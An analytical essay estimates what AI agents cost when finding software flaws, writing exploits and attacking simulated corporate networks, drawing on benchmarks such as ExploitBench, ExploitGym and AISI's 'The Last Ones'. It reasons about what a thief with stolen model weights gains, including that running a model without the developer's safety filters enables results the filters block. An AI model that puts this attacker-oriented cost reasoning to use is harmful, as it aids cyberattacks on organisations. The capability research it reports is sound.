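On the same 20 tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 and no added method cost $132.65 and solved 17. OpenCode with a cheap model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, cost $4.38 and solved all 20, or 22 cents each. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the difference can't be attributed to either alone. Codex also cost three times as much per task here as on the first ten, so average cost depends heavily on which tasks are included.

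CyberGym costs a few cents to a few dollars per solved task, which looks thousands of times cheaper than the main find in OpenBSD. One reason is that the benchmark's flaws are public, so a model's training data may have included them. Carlini and colleagues avoid known flaws because it is hard to tell whether a model discovered a flaw or reproduced it from its training data. A bigger reason for the gap is that every CyberGym task contains a flaw and comes with an entry point that leads to it, whereas the agents searching OpenBSD had to look through many files that contained nothing serious.

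### Whether small models can do the same

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, a dispute began over how much of the work lies in looking through those files. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that the advantage comes from the system around the model and that small, cheap models can already do much of the analysis. Fort founded AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws.

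He took the OpenBSD flaw and a 17-year-old flaw that lets an attacker take over a server running FreeBSD, a related operating system. Anthropic had publicised both. He gave eight small or cheap models only the function that contained each flaw and asked whether it was safe. All eight models, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Only one worked out the OpenBSD flaw completely.

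Fort's tests leave out the search. Somebody had already found the right function among tens of thousands of files, and the OpenBSD prompt hinted at the kind of error involved. Fort acknowledged this and called his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

A reader then objected that one of the models still called the FreeBSD function vulnerable when given the repaired version. Fort ran the same test three times on each of six models, and only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repair every time. In a search, recognising sound code matters more than spotting the flaw, because nearly all the code a model reads is sound. If one function in 100,000 has a serious flaw and the model wrongly flags 10% of the rest, its operator has to examine about 10,000 false alarms to find the flaw.

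In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, had models do more of the search. It gave five models the whole file instead of only the function containing the flaw, with eight tries each. None reliably found the OpenBSD or FreeBSD flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight tries. When Semgrep showed the models only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each identified the flaw in all eight tries. Even the whole-file test left out most of the search, because the testers had already picked the right file.

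But a third security company, Vidoc Security, reported in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* that Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three tries, again starting from the right file. The model first divided the file into chunks, 42 for FreeBSD, and a separate agent then examined each chunk and could look elsewhere in the program if needed. This probably explains most of the disagreement with Semgrep. A scaffold can do automatically what Fort had done by hand, and the model does better when it looks at a small piece of code. This approach doesn't always work, since GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three tries and neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw.

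Vidoc's scans cost up to $30 per file. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files, so scanning them all once at that price would cost about a million dollars. When a full scan is this expensive, it helps to score the files first and start with those most likely to contain vulnerabilities, as Anthropic does.

### Scanning a whole kernel

In a second article, *System Over Model*, Fort responded to the objection about the search by doing one. For every file, his scanner has a cheap model write a briefing, look for flaws, and then review its own findings several times. The scanner doesn't run the program or decide for itself where to look next. It went through the FreeBSD kernel, 7.5 million lines of code, in ten hours. That scan, a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, and tests of six models cost less than $100 in total.

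That total is believable. At ten tokens a line, the FreeBSD kernel comes to 75 million tokens, and reading it once at the scanner's price of $0.20 per million costs $15. Even at the $25 per million that Fort assumes for Mythos Preview, a single reading would cost less than $2,000. Reading all the code once is therefore a small part of the cost of an expensive search. The cost rises when agents spend many turns investigating and testing a suspected vulnerability.

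Hundreds of the scan's findings remained after the models' own review. Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs. FreeBSD's developers confirmed some of them. When Fort wrote, they were still investigating a memory error about 26 years old. The $100 doesn't include the time people spent on this work.

An independent test shows how large that hidden cost can be. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with two open models on about 50 files of the FreeBSD kernel, including the one with the famous flaw. With Gemma, a model that fits on a single consumer chip, the scanner kept 30 findings. One was a real defect, but not the famous flaw. When clearbluejar repeated the scan on only the file containing that flaw, Gemma found it in all 17 tries. The first miss was bad luck, but the scanner regularly raised false alarms.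 An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut the 30 findings to five. Together, the experiments used 10.8 million tokens and cost about $12.

Fort's claim about small models is largely right for a flaw as plain as the one in FreeBSD. Cheap models recognise it, and a simple scaffold can show them every file for very little money. The evidence for subtler flaws is much weaker. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a penetration tester, Fort doesn't claim in the second article to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw with cheap models. The review also notes AISLE's commercial interest in the argument.

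Results from other programs are mixed. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and Fort says in a comment on the review that AISLE's system then found six more. In Firefox, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security bugs that the developers fixed in April 2026. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* found that an open model beat Mythos at detecting one class of flaw, for $4.29 a run. However, Semgrep scored the two models by different methods and had set Mythos to look for many classes at once.

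If a thief needs only obvious flaws, free models can find them, and there is little reason to steal a frontier model for that purpose. A stolen frontier model is most valuable for finding flaws that cheap models miss. The main example of such a flaw, in OpenBSD, took Anthropic a thousand runs to find.

### DARPA's competition

Most of the cost figures so far come from companies with something to sell. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American military research agency DARPA, provides figures from a different kind of source. In its 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in 53 challenges with no human help. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, the final lasted about 143 hours, and each team had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

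The teams spent much less than that. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total at $359,000, including $82,000 for 1.9 million requests to language models. The systems analysed 54 million lines of code and found 54 of the 70 flaws known to the organisers, plus 18 real ones that the organisers had not planted.

DARPA advertised the result as an average cost of about $152 per task. Like Anthropic's $50, this number depends on what is counted. Dividing the total cost by $152 gives about 2,400 successes, but the teams found only 72 different flaws. The other successes were repairs, reports and repeat discoveries of the same flaws by different teams. The competition cost about $5,000 per distinct flaw, or about $1,100 for the language models alone. Those amounts overstate what a single searcher would spend, since seven teams did the same work in parallel, but $152 greatly understates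 the cost of finding an unknown flaw.

More than three quarters of the money went to general cloud computing, and less than a quarter went to language models. A searcher with a similar mix of spending needs fewer AI chips than the total bill suggests. The money for models may still have been well spent. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, says that the top two teams spent the most on language models and that the third-place team spent about half as much. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent $29,400 on them. With only three teams in the comparison, the link between spending and rank could easily be chance.

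None of these bills includes the work of building the scaffold. UC Santa Barbara reports in *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* that its team used more than ten billion tokens over the two years it spent developing its entry. That is about a quarter of the tokens that a thousand runs of the 200-turn agent would read. A thief who steals only the weights may not need to repeat that work, because OpenCode, the cheapest and most successful scaffold in Lu and Chen's comparison, is free to download.

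## What it costs to write exploits and attack networks

A flaw is of little use to an attacker until someone writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker shouldn't have, such as control of the machine. By this stage the agent already knows its target, so it no longer reads through thousands of files. Most of the compute goes into one long run in which every step depends on the one before it.

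That changes the arithmetic. A search can waste thousands of runs as long as one succeeds, whereas a single mistake can end a chain of dependent steps. If a run has k steps and the agent gets each one right with probability q, the chance that it finishes is

**q^k**

If any error ends a run, an agent that gets 96% of its steps right finishes 27% of its 32-step runs, and one that gets 98% right finishes 52%. Real agents can notice an error and go back, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show why a slightly better model may save as much compute as a much larger cluster would provide. More chips do little to speed up a single run, because each step can't start until the previous one ends. They mainly let the operator do more runs at once.

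### Linux exploits from published flaws

The cheapest way to write an exploit is to start from a flaw that somebody else has already found. Many machines run without the latest updates, so attackers can still use a flaw long after a fix is released. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory errors in the Linux kernel, all from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of these attempts succeeded.

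The team documented two of the exploits. The first cost under $1,000 at Anthropic's normal prices and took half a day. The second, which also needed another flaw, cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Neither needed human help after the first prompt. The team chose these two because they showed the model's abilities best, so they may have been harder than most. If each of the 40 attempts had cost $2,000, the total would have been $80,000, or less than $4,000 per working exploit. This is a guess, since failed attempts may have run longer.

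In a few cases the model referred to published exploit walkthroughs, which makes the results a weaker guide to how it would handle new flaws. This hardly matters for attacks on old flaws, because any attacker can use the same walkthroughs. The exploits' dependence on system configuration is a more practical limit. Both documented exploits rely on a setting that most hardened machines disable, and Carlini and colleagues expect that compiling the kernel with different options would also break both exploits.

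A $2,000 exploit adds only a tenth to the $20,000 that Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD. But many flaws never lead to an exploit. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw can only crash a machine, and only between 21 and 40 of the 100 Linux flaws gave the model full control. An attacker who has to find new flaws may have to pay to find several before one is usable.

### ExploitBench

Two academic benchmarks from May 2026 give costs for many more attempts, including the failures. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Chrome and Edge. The agent received the faulty version of V8 and the repair, which shows where the flaw is, and had 300 turns to exploit the flaw. A program graded its progress on five levels, from reaching the faulty code to full code execution, where V8 runs whatever code the attacker chooses. V8's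 usual defences stayed on. Each model had three plain trials per flaw and three coached ones, in which the scaffold prompted it to continue if it stopped early and to wrap up as the limit approached.

Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 flaws in the plain variant and 16 in the coached one. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 21 different flaws across the two variants. None of the other eight models reached full code execution in either variant, though GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

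A plain run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, and a coached run cost $299. The 123 plain runs therefore cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. At the average price, coached runs on only the 23 remaining flaws would have cost about $21,000 and added three exploits, at about $7,000 each. Someone who needs an exploit for one particular flaw may therefore have to pay the higher price, or may get no exploit at all if the flaw is like the 20 that Mythos Preview never exploited.

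Failed runs probably account for most of the spending, because the scaffold ends a run as soon as it succeeds. On one of the easier flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three trials, at a median of 118 turns and $43. In the plain variant, the scaffold never shortened the agent's history, so the cost of a run should have grown faster than its length, as it does for the 200-turn agent described earlier. Scaling up from those medians, a 300-turn run would cost $109 if cost rose in proportion to the number of turns, and $278 if it rose with the square. The average of $204, which mixes short and long runs, lies between the two.

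At the $25 per million tokens that Fort assumed for Mythos Preview, $204 pays for about 8 million fresh input tokens, compared with the equivalent of about 5 million for the 200-turn agent. An attempt at a browser exploit is therefore a long agent run, but not an unusually long one.

The scaffold again made a large difference to the cost. GPT-5.5 cost $51 per run in the plain variant and $10 in Codex, where it also got slightly further. Codex manages the history and lets the model stop early. When Lee and Brumley sent their requests directly to the companies that run the models, about 99% of the input came from the cache. Using a commercial gateway instead lost all the caching and doubled the cost. Caching therefore saved half the cost, less than the 88% calculated for the 200-turn agent, which suggests that these agents spent a larger share of their money on written reasoning.

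Weaker models may gain little from a larger budget. Lee and Brumley note that failed runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit, and they conclude that the models lacked the necessary reasoning rather than enough turns. (They also write that each new level takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their milestones for Mythos Preview don't support this. It typically had limited control by turn 60 and full code execution between turns 110 and 200.) If they are right about the reasoning, a thief with a second-rate model can't compensate with more chips, at least on targets this hard.

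### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a broader set of 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent started with an input that triggers the flaw and had two hours to get unauthorised code to run. To prove it had succeeded, it had to retrieve a secret value, and a second agent checked that it had used the intended flaw. Each model got one attempt per flaw. In the main test, the researchers switched off the standard defences that make exploits harder to write.

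Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. If exploits that used some other flaw also count, the totals rise to 226 and 210, and an attacker would have no reason to leave them out. Dividing each model's total bill by its successes with the intended flaw gives the following costs:

| Model | Successes | Average cost of a successful run | Average cost of any run | Cost per success, with failures |
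|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

GPT-5.5 cost the most per run and the least per success. The last four rows have too few successes to rank reliably, but GPT-5.5 cost far less per success than most of them. Opus 4.7's runs were cheap because it often judged a flaw unexploitable and gave up early. It may sometimes have been right, since nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited. An attacker who could tell in advance which flaws were unexploitable would pay less than the amounts in the last column.

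Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview used an average of 102 minutes and 289 model calls per flaw, but they give no dollar figure. At that rate, the full set of 898 flaws took about 1,500 hours of agent time, or nearly ten hours per success, compared with almost nine for GPT-5.5. Agents can work in parallel, so a hundred of them would get through the set in less than a day. Each agent had four ordinary processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory to run the target program, so a hundred would occupy a few large servers in addition to the AI chips.

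When the researchers switched the standard defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to three. The other four models in the table had no successes. If a run costs the same with the defences on, GPT-5.5 would cost about $1,500 per success and GPT-5.4 about $7,600. GPT-5.5's advantage in cost per success grows from less than twofold to about fivefold as the target becomes more realistic. For a thief with few chips, this is another reason to steal the newest weights, even if they need more compute per token.

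The $1,500 is also close to the $1,400 per flaw in *ExploitBench* and the $1,000 to $2,000 for Anthropic's Linux exploits. The three figures come from different models, targets and ways of counting, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, in all three cases a working exploit for a known flaw cost in the low thousands of dollars.

Companies with an interest in the results supplied much of this evidence. Anthropic ran the Claude models for *ExploitBench* and gave the records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. It also ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview for *ExploitGym*, whose authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI concludes from its own index of cyber ability that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploiting flaws. This support is only partly independent, because the index draws on the same two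 benchmarks.

*ExploitGym* also shows what a thief gains by running the weights without the developer's controls. Its main results come from special access programmes in which the companies switch off their safety filters. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on, it made no progress towards an exploit, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. An outsider who buys access to the same model therefore can't easily get these results.

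### What an exploit is worth

According to the few-copies argument, one success can be worth far more than the compute spent on it. Browser exploits have a public price. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of the V8 flaws in *ExploitBench*. That is about seven times the average cost of Mythos Preview's successes.

Flaws in financial software can be worth much more. Cheng and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. They chose 12 contracts that attackers had robbed in 2026, copied them into a simulation and gave the model eight tries at each. It exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next best model. Even if each of the 96 attempts had cost $2,000, the compute would have cost less than 1% of that sum.

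This comparison makes the attack look more profitable than it would be, because the researchers already knew that these 12 contracts had exploitable flaws. A real thief would have to examine many sound contracts to find the flawed ones, and find them before anyone else did. Even so, the gap between $192,000 and $35 million would pay for a great deal of searching.

### A simulated corporate network

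An exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine. To take over an organisation's network, the attacker has to move from machine to machine, using access to each one to reach the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can do this alone. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours.

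In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulated network, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

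With ten runs each, the improvement from three successes to six could be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 65% for the first rate and 26% to 88% for the second. The result on the second network makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

By the formula for chains, an agent that finishes 3 runs in 10 gets 96.3% of steps right, and one that finishes 6 in 10 gets 98.4%. At 96.3%, the average run should get through about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. So it probably failed more often in the later steps than in the earlier ones, which means a failed run uses many tokens before the agent gets stuck.

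AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and thinks performance would still improve beyond that. The budget is in tokens, not dollars, so any price is an estimate. If the 100 million tokens include text that the model rereads, in proportions similar to those of the 200-turn agent, a full run would cost about $120 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, or $300 at the prices Fort assumed for Mythos Preview, which are two and a half times as high. If the budget covers only new text, processing it once at $25 per million tokens would cost $2,500, and rereading would add to that.

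At a success rate of 3 in 10, an operator needs nine runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and at 6 in 10, four runs are enough. Four full runs use 400 million tokens, about a hundredth of what a thousand runs of the 200-turn agent would use. On these figures, attacking one undefended network uses far fewer tokens than a large search for unknown flaws. The totals become comparable only with many targets, since four attempts at each of 100 networks would use up to 40 billion tokens.

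The time a task takes people is a poor guide to how many tokens a model needs for it. In a separate set of shorter tests, AISI gives a model up to 2.5 million tokens per task to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. Experts would need more than eight hours for each of the six longest tasks, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within that limit. The network attack takes people perhaps twice as long, but AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens for it.

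### Defenders, access and operators

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, which makes an attack more likely to succeed and lets the attacker try again if it fails. An agent that writes an exploit works on a copy of the software on its operator's own machines, so it can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing. An agent inside a company's network may trigger an alarm at its first mistake, and the defenders can then shut it out and repair the weakness it used. If they do, an attacker with a 60% chance of success per run gets only one run, so more compute can't raise that chance through retries. More compute can still help the attacker rehearse beforehand or try other companies. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

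Defenders can use agents too, perhaps at a lower cost. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on attack tasks rose steadily with spending, while on defensive questions the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. The defensive questions were fixed and scored as right or wrong, and answering them is probably easier than noticing an intruder in a busy network. But if checking an alarm takes 20 calls, a defender can check many alarms for the price of one long attack.

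AISI's agents also start inside the network. A real attacker has to get in first, with a stolen password or an exploit for an internet-facing machine, and may fail. If one attempt in five succeeds, attackers have to try about five targets for each network they get into. That doesn't necessarily take five times as much compute, since a failed attempt may be short.

Both exploit benchmarks make a similar simplification, because the agent knows exactly which version of the software it faces and can test against it. Lee and Brumley note that their scores don't measure whether an exploit still works when the attacker is unsure of the version, whether it evades security software, or whether the attacker can keep control afterwards. They did require some reliability, giving credit only when an exploit worked in three rounds with different memory layouts. Reliability matters because a real attacker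 may get only one chance to use an exploit. Cheng and colleagues report that, for one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that works almost every time, while the publicly known ones had depended on luck.

How much human work remains is unclear. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. But the team spent several days checking and describing the two Linux exploits, and once they worked with the model to turn a browser exploit into a more serious attack. A criminal wouldn't have to write a description, but would still have to choose the targets, check that the exploits work and decide what to do with the access.

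## How success grows with the token budget

Lee and Brumley thought that their weaker models failed at browser exploits because they couldn't reason well enough, and that more turns wouldn't have helped. But AISI expected results on its simulated corporate network to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. Both may be right, since the value of a larger budget depends on the task and the model. Several groups have measured the effect by giving the same models increasing budgets on the same tasks.

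### Larger budgets on security tasks

Most tests of agents stop each run at a fixed number of tokens or turns to limit costs. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, raised these limits on tasks from their own private collections. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported the results in March 2026.

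The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. That is about six tasks at most, since AISI's full suite has 71, so the exact share could easily be due to chance. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older models did. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

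The runs were cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Even a $60 run that used all 50 million tokens would cost $1.20 per million, the same as the 200-turn agent at GPT-6 Astra's rates with caching. Irregular paid less than $1 per run on easy challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones and close to $100 on a few.

### The cost of each further gain

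AISI's result has a simple form:

**success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens)**

Here b is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the budget adds. As an illustration, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or by 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 5.4 points. At that rate, every ten additional points multiply the budget by 3.6, so the model needs about 181 million tokens to reach 40% and about 657 million to reach 50%. At $1.20 per million tokens, the cost rises from $60 at 30% to $217 at 40% and $788 at 50%. The line must eventually flatten because success can't exceed 100%, but if it stayed straight, the model would need 113 billion tokens to reach 90%.

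An operator who can try again doesn't need to push a single run that far. Irregular recommends looking at the cost per success, with failed runs included. For the imaginary model, if every run uses its whole budget, the numbers are:

| Budget per run | Success rate | Runs per success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 20 | 40 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 5.7 | 57 million |
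| 50 million | 30% | 3.3 | 167 million |
| 181 million | 40% | 2.5 | 453 million |

Twenty short runs cost less than a quarter as much as three or four long ones, but an agent that stops after a few thousand tokens almost never succeeds. On their difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose again as more of the money went to runs that had already gone wrong.

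### One task or a whole suite

The table uses 30% as the chance of success on one task, but AISI's rates are averages over many tasks. An agent that averages 30% might have a 30% chance on every task, or it might always solve 30% of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the first case, an operator can keep retrying with short runs. In the second, retrying doesn't help, and solving more tasks requires a larger budget per run or a better model.

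The average success rate would rise in the same way whether success on each task grows gradually or jumps once the budget is large enough. Suppose each task needs some minimum number of tokens, and these minimums are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the budget then makes the same number of extra tasks solvable.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post, supports the idea that a task needs a minimum number of tokens. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Even in these runs, tasks that take people longer needed more tokens. AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long would take 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The post's rounded examples rise much faster than the power law, from thousands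 of tokens for a minute's work to billions for a week's. The full analysis isn't out yet, so the exact relation is unclear.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why the cost of inference is going up. Models may be completing larger tasks, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. The distinction matters for a thief with one target. If larger tasks explain most of the growth, the price of a particular exploit needn't rise, however many tokens other people's agents use on a month of programming.

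AISI also estimates how the 80% time horizon grows with the token budget. This horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the current frontier, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, so a budget 20 times larger makes the horizon about seven times longer. Both figures are uncertain. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so 14 is an extrapolation. The 2-hour figure appears to come from a trend across many models, but AISI says elsewhere that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solve nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens. For these two models, the gains from larger budgets must therefore come from harder tasks such as the network attack, which no model completed with a budget below 30 million tokens.

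### Software, mathematics and medicine

Security might be a special case, so AISI's researchers ran a similar test in other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers ran six of the models on the five benchmarks outside security, and took the results for AISI's short security tasks and its network attack from earlier tests.

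To add compute, the researchers raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and let the agent submit up to 999 answers instead of one. In half of the runs the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the rest it learned only that the answer had been saved.

The next table compares each benchmark's usual budget (the upper end where published budgets vary) with the larger one. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain that a tenfold increase would bring at the same rate.

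| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Jobs at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
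| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For each tenfold increase in token budget, TerminalBench gains almost as much as FrontierMath. Its raw gain is small, but its budget rose by only 37%, while Humanity's Last Exam got 78 times its usual budget. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench stayed flat as the budget grew. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

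McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if its slope at the largest budget is less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all ten models on the short security tasks and all six on TerminalBench were still improving. On HealthBench, every model was flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results for the other benchmarks were mixed. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported no plateau for earlier models on the network attack, but Mythos Preview leveled off there after completing most of the steps.

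A curve can go flat when most of the budget is still unspent because an agent that has settled on an answer gains nothing from more tokens. In the runs where agents weren't told whether they were right, a separate model ended the run once the agent had given the same answer at least three times in a row. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, more than 90% of these runs ended that way, and fewer than 8% used up their tokens. A better scaffold might push agents to try something else. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used a simple scaffold and treat their results as a lower bound.

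Newer models generally reached higher scores at the largest budgets. On the short security tasks, the newer model in nearly every pair also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. This pattern was not clear on SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam. This may be why *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token.

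### Why an automatic check matters

Parallel attempts only help someone who can tell which run succeeded. For most of the security tasks described so far, a program can check this, so the operator can start a thousand runs without reading the failed ones. If an expert has to judge each result, the expert's time soon costs more than the tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues compared parallel runs with single runs. They took the largest budget for each benchmark, divided it among ten independent runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Scores rose most on the medical benchmark HealthBench, from 50% to 78%, and rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. They rose only 3 to 6 points on the software benchmarks and FrontierMath. A user would get the 78% only with a perfect judge to pick the best answer, and medicine doesn't have one that runs automatically. A patient with ten answers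 would still need a doctor to find the good one. A small pilot in the same study suggests that a model acting as judge can close much of the gap to a perfect judge on some benchmarks.

For software and mathematics, a program can identify a successful run among several, but each run still has to be long enough to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten shorter runs did better than one long run only when the total budget reached at least 23 million tokens. Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The comparison didn't include the security tasks.

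Dividing a token budget among a few sessions may work best. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested coding agents on numerically scored problems whose solutions can always be improved. After an agent had compacted its context a few times, it improved no faster than it would have by starting afresh and keeping the best result. On a shape-packing puzzle, with 100 million tokens in total, three sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones. They led the single session by 264 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means winning about 82% of the time.

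A check also helps the agent during a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent resubmit added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told it whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. On HealthBench, agents without this information often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A thief looking for crashes in a copy of a program can give the agent this feedback with almost no effort, but can't do so for a plan that can only be tested by carrying it out.

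### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematics allows an even stricter check, because a computer can verify, line by line, a proof written in the programming language Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them as the hardest and most interesting of those still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, and had to deliver a proof or disproof in Lean.

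Only one of five models, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, including the official run, the model solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
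|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The remaining seven problems had fewer than two completed attempts each.

The problems seem to have different minimum budgets rather than a shared success rate. Astra solved two of them on every attempt and made no visible progress on most of the others. It solved three more only with a second or third attempt or a larger budget. Cost also varied a lot for the same problem. The most expensive solution to problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest.

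*FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's paper on the benchmark, divides the $300 limit per attempt by the 3% success rate to get an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution. The real cost of the official run was higher. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch AI's software counted its tokens at an older model's price, and attempts that were supposed to stop at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Astra also solved problem 1 in that run, but Epoch AI left it out of the score because it cost $405. At the true prices, the run cost about $37,000 and solved three problems, or about $12,000 each. The other attempts cost more than $180,000 and solved two more problems, or about $90,000 each. Returns fell steeply, as they would on a logarithmic curve, though Epoch AI wasn't trying to spend efficiently.

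Part of the cost comes from checking the proof. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, which can take a huge amount of work. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines of Lean code. The alternative is to have people check proofs written in ordinary language. In First Proof, a project that does this, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. If all 192 attempts in the table had ended in a claimed proof, finding the 14 correct ones this way would have taken 384 to 576 reviews.

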